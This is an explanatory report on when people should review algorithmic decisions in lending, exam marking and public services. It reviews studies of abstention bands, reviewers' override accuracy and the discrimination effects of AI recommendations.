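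Reviewing the cases with the highest entropy and reviewing those closest to the lender's cut-off can select entirely different people. Suppose a default costs ten times as much as wrongly refusing a good customer. The lender should then refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in eleven, or about 9%. An applicant at that cut-off has an entropy of 0.44 bits. If the model abstains when entropy is above 0.9 bits, a person will review applicants with a default risk of roughly 32% to 68%, all of whom the lender would refuse anyway. A lender with a cut-off far from 50% should therefore centre the review band on the cut-off.

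The ten-to-one cost ratio comes from *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), which tests a third approach, based on conformal prediction, on 15 datasets, including credit card defaults in Taiwan. The model returns a set of possible answers, and past cases determine how large the set must be to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the set contains only "will repay" or only "will default", the system decides. If it contains both or neither, a person reviews the case.

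The 90% guarantee can be misleading because it is an average over all borrowers, most of whom repay. In the Taiwanese data, the set included the true answer for only 58% of the people who defaulted. When Singh and colleagues calibrated the method separately for defaulters and non-defaulters, that figure rose to 90%. But across all the datasets, this version did not give exactly one answer in 38% of cases, which is a lot of work for reviewers. Anyone buying a model that abstains should ask for its error rate on each outcome and the share of cases it sends to people.

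None of these methods accounts for how good the reviewer is. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to account for this by training a system to choose between its own prediction and a human decision. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared two ways of ranking cases for review. The first used only the model's uncertainty, calculated as *p*(1 − *p*), and even this did better than either full automation or purely human work. The second predicted the algorithm's error and the human's error separately for each case, and its gains were larger. In the lending example, the second method would rank cases where the figures are 35 and 25 above cases that are as hard for the reviewer as for the algorithm.

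### Whether reviewers do better on uncertain cases

Some of the best evidence from lending goes against the assumption behind a band, which is that people judge the cases inside it better than the model does. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned each application to a person or an algorithm. The experiment covered 140,000 applications, according to Jansen and colleagues' 2020 working paper. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. People and the algorithm performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones, the kind a band tends to send them.

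Khoei found a result more favourable to human reviewers, but only after the Covid pandemic began. The finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen automate many more applications above certain credit scores, so Khoei compared loans just above and just below those scores. Before the pandemic, defaults did not differ significantly. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often than the manual ones. Human underwriters had reduced loan sizes and shortened repayment periods, and Khoei suggests that they anticipated layoffs that the models could not predict. The affected scores were fairly high, so this does not contradict the experiment's finding about risky borrowers. Lenders that used both methods moved only modestly more loans to manual review during the pandemic because their underwriters had little spare time, so a lender that plans to widen its band in a crisis needs enough underwriters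 beforehand.

The reviewer's advantage also depends on the model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from an AI system. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. In a later version of the paper, they estimated that replacing the 2024 model with a frontier model from mid-2026 would send far fewer cases to people and make the gain over full automation negligible. This result may not carry over to credit, because a model can look up or recall whether a statement is true, but not whether a borrower will lose a job next year. But a lender that upgrades its model should measure again which band of cases to send to people.

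Singh and colleagues estimate that, in their standard settings, sending cases to people saves money only if the reviewer is wrong in fewer than about 18% of them. The reviewer in the example is wrong 25% of the time, which is above that limit, although the limit comes from simulated reviewers and depends on the costs and data. An organisation can estimate its own reviewers' error rate with seeded cases. It can also send a random half of the uncertain cases to reviewers, let the model decide the rest, and compare how many loans each half produces and how many default.

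### Who ends up in the band

Models tend to be less certain about people who resemble few of the past customers in their data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine what this means for a lender under British law. They compare withholding uncertain predictions from the loan officer, who then decides unaided, with showing those predictions alongside a yellow flag warning of the uncertainty.

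If the officer agrees with the model's recommendation on a flagged application, whether to approve or refuse, the flag doesn't change the outcome. The officer may instead approve a loan that the model would have refused, perhaps because the officer knows something that the limited data left out. Officers may also refuse loans that the model would have approved, possibly out of prejudice or because the flag made them nervous.

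The effect on a group of applicants depends on which recommendations officers override. Suppose the model would approve 50 of 100 flagged applicants from an under-represented group. If officers overturn ten refusals and two approvals, 58 people get loans. If they overturn two refusals and ten approvals, only 42 do. The override rate is 12% in both cases, so a lender has to record whether each override was an approval or a refusal and compare the results between groups.

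Sargeant and colleagues consider the flag easier to defend than withholding the prediction. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions discards information and sends some applicants into a separate process that may be slower and less consistent. But Sargeant and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios and accept that flags may not improve decisions. The loss of information may also be small, since Agarwal and colleagues found in the fact-checking experiment that people who handled only uncertain cases did about equally well with and without the AI's assessment.

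There is less evidence from education. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a pupil will answer a maths question correctly. The models abstained on about a fifth of predictions. The abstention rate was similar for girls and boys (19% to 22%) but higher in Years 9 to 11 (22% to 29%) than in Years 5 to 8 (15% to 18%), probably because older pupils get harder questions. An uneven rate is not necessarily unfair, but a school should know the cause before it accepts the difference.

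### Errors outside the band

A model calculates its confidence from the data it receives, so its confidence can be high even when wrong data lead to a wrong decision. If a credit bureau mixes up two people with the same name, the applicant's file may list the other person's three unpaid debts, and the model may refuse the loan with high confidence. A check for inconsistent data will not catch the error if the false record is consistent with the rest of the file.

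The form can cause the same problem by leaving something out, which is why the applicant with the severance payment would have got a red light instead of a yellow one. Another banker told Züger and colleagues about a home loan for parents on parental leave. An employee understood their situation and processed the loan manually. In both cases, the applicants depended on someone at the bank noticing that the form did not fit. Nobody is there to notice this when people apply online, but a lender could ask applicants whether anything important is missing and send their answers to a person.

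Otherwise, the organisation finds these errors only when an applicant contests the decision or when it checks confident cases at random. The 8% error rate for reviewers in the example does not reliably predict how often they will be wrong on contested decisions, because applicants may bring a payslip or a corrected credit report that neither the model nor the reviewer had before. The organisation also needs random checks, since few people contest an approval. These checks have to include outside evidence, because a reviewer who reads the same wrong data will probably reach the same wrong answer.

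The lender with 1,000 reviews a month might therefore use 750 for uncertain cases, 150 for people who ask for review, and 100 for random checks of confident cases. The 750 reviews remove 75 errors, 25 fewer than if the lender had used all 1,000 on uncertain cases. But the lender can meet its legal duties to people who ask for review, and it has a chance of finding faults it does not know about. If a fault affects 1% of confident cases and the reviewer always recognises it, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one example, and three months of checks have a 95% chance. A second person should confirm any change prompted by a random check, because review by one person makes decisions in confident cases slightly worse on average.

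The split should be flexible. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for sending a case to an expert changes with the queue, since a new case delays those behind it. If requests for review exceed 150, the lender has to take time from the band or hire more staff, because it cannot refuse people who have a right to review.

### Routing exam scripts to human markers

Exam boards can use the same reasoning for essays, and they have an advantage over lenders because a panel of experts can mark any essay again. They can measure how often the machine and an ordinary marker each differ from the panel, then send the marker only the kinds of essay on which the marker agrees with the panel more often than the machine does. Several scoring programs already send some essays to people, including the one Texas uses for its state tests. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026)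 describes two established programs. E-rater does not score essays it flags as unscorable and sends large disagreements to a second human marker, while the Intelligent Essay Assessor sends people the essays it has low confidence in scoring.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language exams, found that automated systems outperformed individual human raters on every measure. The raters had particular trouble with the highest level, C2. Sending a difficult C2 essay to one rater could therefore make the score less accurate, and an exam board might do better to combine the machine's score with two people's scores.

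Confident errors occur in marking too. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) compares three generations of AI marking on the same 252 handwritten physics exams from ETH Zurich. The first system marked each exam ten times and accepted the result if the scores were similar. This rule accepted 84% of the exams but hardly improved agreement with the teaching assistants who had marked them. One reason was that the software first converted the handwriting into text. If it misread an answer, all ten runs marked the same misreading and the score looked reliable. The second study set aside questions on which the AI had given no marks, on the assumption that the student had skipped them, but the assistants had given some credit for 43% of these questions.

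The 2026 system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the scanned pages directly and flags the parts that a person should check. It accepted 62.8% of the marking judgments without review. With the flagged parts included, the assistants' scores accounted for 94% of the variation in the AI's total scores, up from 46% in the first study. Excluding the flagged parts raised the figure to 98%, although some of that rise may be because the remaining totals cover different amounts of work for each student. Kortemeyer warns that the flags are not calibrated probabilities that a mark is correct. An exam board would still need to go back to the original pages and re-mark a random sample of the unflagged answers.

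School matching needs a different way to pick out borderline cases, because deferred acceptance makes no forecast and so has no confidence level. An authority could look for children whose place depends on a small difference in a recorded fact, such as a few metres in the distance to the school, and have someone check that fact before places become final.

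## Whether reviewers correct wrong recommendations in experiments

Lenders' records rarely show which recommendations were wrong, but researchers can run experiments using cases whose right answer they know. They can then measure a reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer changes, and false override rate, which is the share of right recommendations the reviewer changes. A reviewer who overrides at random changes wrong and right recommendations at the same rate, so review can help only if the catch rate is higher than the false override rate. Few experiments report both rates. In several that do, reviewers changed many recommendations but were no more likely to change wrong ones than right ones.

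### Bankers and recruiters in Italy and Germany

The experiment closest to a bank's daily work comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes how 1,411 banking and human resources professionals chose between applicants for loans or jobs in the summer of 2023.

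The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In the task that stood for a loan, they received experimental money worth about €4.30, which then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. In the task that stood for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

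Each of the 1,411 professionals saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers warned the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

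The professionals took little notice of either AI. Even when the overall grades were two steps apart, such as a plus against a minus, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but the groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one. Such weak influence is not unusual. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a 2019 experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

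The AI still changed whom the professionals chose. When deciding alone, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

People can mostly ignore an AI and still pass on its bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 professionals each choose between a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and the AI always recommends the man. Ten follow the recommendation. The other 90 ignore it, and 47 of them choose the woman and 43 the man. The man is then chosen 53 times out of 100, so the AI seems to have hardly any influence, but it has turned a small preference for women into a small preference for men. It has this effect because it favors the man every time, while the professionals' own preferences differ and partly cancel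 out.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support this: the professionals followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one, so they did not correct its bias. They did dilute the bias by ignoring most of the AI's advice, good and bad alike, and the AI would probably have treated women much worse if it had decided by itself.

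The study provides less evidence about whether reviewers correct plain mistakes. The generic lending model was more accurate than the fair one when the researchers tested them (92% against 85%), so its advice was unfair but good for the reviewer's pay. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that tells reviewers to watch for discrimination but rewards them only for loans that perform creates the same conflict.

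### Earlier experiments on loans and pupils

Older experiments mostly used people with no professional experience of the task. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports two that they ran in March 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In one, 732 people each estimated the chance of default for 40 LendingClub loans from 2015. They saw seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and credit score, and most also saw a model's estimate based on the same facts.

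Green and Chen scored each estimate of the chance of default as 1 − (*prediction* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who gives a 30% chance of default to a borrower who repays scores 0.91. People working alone averaged 0.757, people who saw the model's estimate averaged 0.802, and the model alone averaged 0.823. Seeing the model's estimate made people more accurate, but the lender would have got better forecasts by using the model alone.

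Averages like these could hide a reviewer who follows the model when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong. Green and Chen looked for this by comparing the model's influence on each estimate with its accuracy in that case. They presented the advice in five ways, and the loan participants relied on it more when it was more accurate in only one of them, a version that listed the main factors behind the estimate. In the second experiment, 1,156 people judged whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and those who saw that version relied on the advice less when it was more accurate. The more confident participants were not more accurate in either experiment.

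Participants in the second experiment also showed racial bias in how they used the advice. When the model estimated a higher risk than they had, participants shown a plain number gave its estimate about half the weight in judging black defendants and about an eighth in judging white defendants. The loan data did not record race, so Green and Chen could not run the same test on lending.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used a task closer to school placement. In 2021, they asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles that included the pupil's favourite subject and family background. Each profile came with a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. For 108 participants the recommendation became the prediction, while the other 184 could change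 it.

The participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. They changed 64% of the better recommendations and 60% of the worst quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 points. Their changes to the worst ones were also smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake".

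One probable reason is that the largest errors concern pupils whose profiles are misleading. A pupil with an average profile may be brilliant at maths, but a reviewer who sees only that profile cannot know this. Participants did choose the model over the human adviser more often when they could adjust its recommendation, which an organisation might welcome.

### Checking court claims for unpaid debts

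Reviewers did better when they had to look up facts instead of forecasting. If a company sues over an unpaid debt and the borrower does not respond, an American court can order payment by default judgment. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so the court's staff have to find any faults in the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case.

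Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check seven legal requirements, such as that the debt not be too old to sue over. For each one, it recommends an answer and quotes the supporting passage from the file.

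In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students using the assistant about 94%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The assistant cut the time per requirement by a quarter.

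Worledge and colleagues report that students using the assistant corrected most of its wrong recommendations, but their text gives no overall percentage. Their other figures allow a rough estimate of how often students also rejected correct recommendations. Over 1,428 judgments, the assistant was wrong about 104 times and the students using it about 90 times. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's 104 errors, fewer than 52 remained, so at least 38 of the students' 90 errors must have occurred where the assistant was right. This implies a catch rate above 50% and a false override rate of at least 3%. Some of those 38 errors may have occurred because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied after ten minutes.

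That is a good result for a reviewer, but the total gain was small because right recommendations greatly outnumbered wrong ones. The gain also varied with the type of defect. Students with the assistant spotted 17 of 18 claims for more money than the original complaint allowed, while those without it spotted 11. The assistant did not help students find problems in the evidence of the debtor's address, which they spotted in 12 of 19 claims with it and 13 without it.

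### A child-welfare hotline with faulty scores

The closest thing to a real test of whether reviewers override wrong recommendations happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that draws on administrative records and shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

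The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family's history could seem to be missing. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the scores staff had seen were correct or close, but some were far too low or too high.

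Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the cases with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then accepted more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, which suggests that the staff's decisions were sound.

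The evidence of correction was weaker for scores that were too high. Staff closed 43% of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases with that label, a modest difference. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that staff corrected overestimates at all. This matters for lending, where an overestimate of risk leads to a wrong refusal. However, whether reviewers are better at correcting overestimates or underestimates may depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount those that were too harsh and, for violent offences, to follow those that were too lenient.

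This was not a controlled experiment, and the recalculated score is only a forecast. Staff may have overridden a low score because of what the caller told them, without suspecting a software fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. The overrides are somewhat reassuring for a bank, but reviewers who correct some of the effects of a software fault will not necessarily notice the fault itself.

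### Teachers and admissions staff

No published study appears to examine what teachers or admissions staff did when a fault showed them wrong scores. The nearest test is an experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of work with a deliberately wrong suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed them which of the five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw work that deserved 8, and the other half saw work that deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested mark came from an AI system and others that it came from a colleague.

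The suggested mark was always wrong by three points, and the teachers could see the evidence, but many of them corrected only part of the error. When the suggestion was too harsh, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the error was 22% larger under the AI label. When the suggestion was too generous, the average error was 1.8 to 1.9 points and the label made no significant difference.

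The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so it cannot show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, even without a suggestion. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered for autumn 2025, includes a comparison group of teachers who get no AI advice.

Testing whether admissions staff correct wrong recommendations is harder because there is often no agreed right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment at a selective American university where officers see a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The university uses no cut-off, and officers weigh the score against the applicant's circumstances and potential. Researchers can measure whether the score influences officers' decisions, but they cannot easily count the wrong recommendations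 that officers corrected.

### Why the results differ

These studies differ most clearly in whether reviewers had information that the system lacked. The professionals choosing between applicants, the people estimating loan defaults and the people predicting maths results all worked from facts that the system had already used. The hotline staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history.

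Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, but did when they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent when the two were not. A loan analyst could make the same mistake by counting a low income and a low score as two warnings when the score is low because of the income.

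It also matters whether a reviewer can see that a recommendation is wrong. The law students could open the quoted page and check the date of the last payment, but nothing in a loan application can prove that a 20% chance of default should have been 10%. The Greek teachers, however, had a list of correct answers and still left much of the error uncorrected. People may not look closely when accepting the recommendation is easiest. Officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, press one button to confirm its assessment or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to figures quoted in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

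Professional expertise helped less than one might expect. The bankers and recruiters did not use the AI's advice well, and DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports similar results for doctors. In two experiments, an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors saw what happened to the patients but missed the error, and seemed no better at spotting it than lay people had been in an earlier study. The hotline staff had more specific experience, because they had been trained to make these decisions from the raw records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. The same question applies to bank analysts who have never assessed an application without a score.

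More feedback does not necessarily improve people's predictions. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who were told after each loan whether the borrower had defaulted scored 0.779 on average, lower than the 0.802 of those who saw the model's estimate without feedback. Many responded to these yes-or-no outcomes by moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%, although one repaid loan is very weak evidence of whether 20% was a good estimate.

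The stakes also differed. The loan participants could earn a bonus of up to $2, while a mistake at the hotline could leave a child in danger. High stakes may make people check more carefully, but none of these experiments varied only the stakes. High stakes alone are clearly not enough. In Los Angeles, where a default judgment can lead to deductions from a person's wages, the audit included a random sample of 92 requests. Six had defects that should have prevented judgment, and the court granted all six.

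## What records of real decisions show about overrides

Records from lenders and schools rarely show which recommendations were wrong, but unlike most experiments, they describe people doing their own jobs, with real money or pupils at stake. They can help answer how often people override recommendations, whether those overrides are right on average, and who gains or loses from them. These questions need separate answers, because a loan officer who overrides often may be wrong most of the time, and overrides that raise a lender's profit may cost its borrowers money.

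### How often people override

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them without human involvement from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards customers who were harder to assess from data alone. The company therefore brought loan officers back to make the final decision.

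The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it recommends refusing. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, decides, and writes down the reasons.

The officers often departed from the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the 18,490 approved loans from 2024 that Chen and colleagues analysed. The officers' average credit limit was 161,846 yuan, compared with the AI's 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2% and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17.

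The 61% figure is not an override rate, because the sample contains only approved loans. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it turned down. Officers who approve 61 people against the AI's advice override 61% of its refusals if they agree with another 39, but only 10% if they agree with another 549. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refuse someone the AI would approve, so nearly all the outright reversals favour the applicant.

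Suppliers that let business customers pay later also routinely depart from recommendations. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores such customers and recommends a credit limit for each. The amount customers owed differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, although for a quarter of the loans there was virtually no difference. Some suppliers required staff to follow the recommendation strictly, while others allowed departures, sometimes only with a senior manager's approval.

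At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider for moving a recommended credit limit up or down. The instructions told staff to draw on their expertise and private information. Adding the slider increased overrides. The gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more among these suppliers than among the others. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more in total.

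Overrides can also become rarer over time. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examines commercial loans for which a scorecard proposes a risk rating and a manager sets the final one, sometimes several steps from the proposed rating. Managers appeared to use less discretion over the years, perhaps because the scorecard improved, which would be good news, or because they relied on it more, which could be automation bias. Overrides would fall in either case, so the override rate alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

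In schools, the override rate can depend on how firmly the authority insists on its rule. In 2010, Wake County, a school district in North Carolina, began using a predicted score to choose pupils for accelerated maths, which leads to algebra in eighth grade. The score, which the software company SAS calculates from earlier test results, is the pupil's chance of passing the state's algebra exam. Pupils scoring 70% or higher were supposed to get a place. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2014) report in *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* that 29% of these pupils did not get one in the first year, compared with 6% two years later. The researchers learned that compliance had improved after a "powerful directive from the superintendent".

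Some of these departures may not have been staff decisions. Course placement usually also depends on what parents and pupils want, and a transcript shows which course a pupil took but not who chose it. Some pupils below the cut-off also got into accelerated maths, and the records don't show who made that decision either.

Course records can be a misleading measure of overrides. In Bergman and colleagues' trial at New York community colleges, the algorithm placed 80% of its students in college-level English, but only 57% enrolled in the course in the first term, according to a 2020 report by MDRC, a non-profit research organisation that helped run the trial. Some had not enrolled at the college at all, and others could put English off until later. A college that counted every mismatch between placement and course as an override would greatly exaggerate how often its staff had intervened.

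### Whether overrides are right on average

Chen and colleagues judged the Chinese officers by comparing the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of its profit on the AI's terms. In one example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same pattern but at the AI's interest rate. With future payments discounted at the rate Chinese banks charge each other, the officer's terms earned 5,933 yuan and the AI's would have earned 3,491. The officer's changes therefore gained 2.44 yuan for every 100 the borrower actually drew.

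Across all the loans, the officers raised average profit by about 9%, from an estimated 12,109 yuan to 13,153. But the average gain was only 0.2 yuan per 100 yuan lent, and about 43% of the loans earned less than they would have on the AI's terms.

Even this modest gain depends on assumptions that favour the officers. In the example, the AI's terms earn about 7 yuan per 100 lent and the officer's about 6, so the officer earns more in total only by lending twice as much. A company with spare money might be satisfied with that, but a company short of funds could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a second, similar borrower on the AI's terms and earned more. Chen and colleagues found that loan size also accounted for most of the difference in profit between officers and AI in the full sample.

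The estimate also counts some defaults against the AI even though the AI advised against those loans. When the AI recommended refusal, the estimate assumes that the company lends the money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate, but it still uses the actual borrower's repayments of principal. The effect is probably small at this company, which eventually recovers the principal on nearly all its loans. It may press late payers through their relatives and business contacts, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A lender that loses more in a default would need to correct for this before trusting the result.

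The study therefore gives only weak evidence that officers recognise good applicants whom the AI would refuse. The loans they approved against its advice earned less than loans that both approved. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the changes in amount, rate and term, overriding a refusal made no significant difference to the officers' contribution.

The slider trial offers firmer evidence because it gave more discretion to randomly chosen suppliers. Over the next two months, the share of payments that became late fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Their customers' Experian credit scores also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. These gains came from private companies with no social media accounts. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference for listed companies or private companies on social media, perhaps because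 the model's data already included most of what the suppliers knew.

Suppliers with the slider did worse on late payment among customers for whom they faced strong competition. They may have accepted this in exchange for more business, since they also had a 68% larger increase in orders. If so, their overrides may have been good business decisions even though they were poor forecasts of payment. Judging a lender's reviewers only on defaults would leave out this kind of benefit, and so would training a model only to predict late payment.

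The trial has several limits. Credit2B's system did not save the slider movements, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from how much each supplier lent. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation in other ways, so the trial compared more discretion with less and did not test a machine working alone. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

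LendingClub, a US online lender, picks some borrowers at random for verification, which lets a person review the interest rate its algorithm has set. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles, some of whom had gone through verification. Those with human review paid significantly higher rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate.

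A higher rate could itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, even if the reviewer had misjudged the borrower. To test for this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 funding shock at LendingClub, which should have moved interest rates for reasons unrelated to any one borrower. They concluded that the reviewers' increases mainly reflected risks the algorithm had missed. They also think part of each increase may be caution, because reviewers worry more about charging a risky borrower too little than about charging a safe one too much.

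This result is more encouraging than those of most of the experiments, since Woo and colleagues believe the reviewers achieved it by reading the same information differently. They may be right, but verification could also have turned up documents or answers that are not in the data, and matching borrowers on their recorded profiles cannot rule this out. LendingClub also verifies some borrowers because their applications call for it, so the comparison depends on how well the matching makes the two groups alike.

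### Machines that beat human underwriters

Other lending studies have found that machines make better decisions than people. In Liu (2022), a machine-learning model did better than the loan officers of a Chinese small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used less hard information than the model, meaning database facts such as income or past debts. They tended to combine these facts in simple, linear ways and to give more weight to whatever stood out.

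In the car-loan experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, the algorithm's loans were more profitable than those priced by human underwriters. The experiment also points to a problem with incentives, because the underwriters set prices too low in order to win customers. Like Liu's officers, they also processed hard information less well, which helps explain their poor results on complex loans.

Liu's study and the one by Jansen and colleagues each compared a person working alone with a machine working alone. The Chinese officers in Chen and colleagues' study and the suppliers with the slider started from the machine's recommendation and changed it. The results are compatible because someone who would do worse than a model over a thousand files can still improve its recommendation in one of them by using information the model lacks.

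One of the models in *Managers versus Machines* predicted the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. It learned to reproduce those ratings whether or not they were right. It also learned how managers weighed the evidence, but some of that evidence was qualitative, such as an assessment of how well the borrowing company was run, and a person presumably still had to provide it.

### What makes an override better or worse

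Chen and colleagues' most useful results are about when officers improve on the AI. To find out what officers knew, the researchers used the reasons officers wrote for each decision. Research assistants sorted 2,000 of these comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work sorted the rest. The comments contain soft information (details that are hard to put in a database), such as whether a borrower's daughters would help repay the loan or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit.

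The table shows how the officers' contribution to profit differed between loans with and without each feature. For comparison, their average contribution was 0.2 yuan per 100 yuan lent.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution, yuan per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.5 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
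| Comment is among the longest quarter | 25% | +0.4 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
| Employee handling the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
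| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
| Officer approves the loan during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.2 |

When a borrower comes from the officer's home province, the loss is about five times the value an officer normally adds. The company assigns applications at random, so it is hard to attribute this loss to differences between borrowers, and favouritism is the obvious explanation. Remote areas matter because officers are supposed to visit and supervise the employees who prepare applications there, and long journeys make that harder. The company contributes to the pressure to keep up with colleagues by showing everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen.

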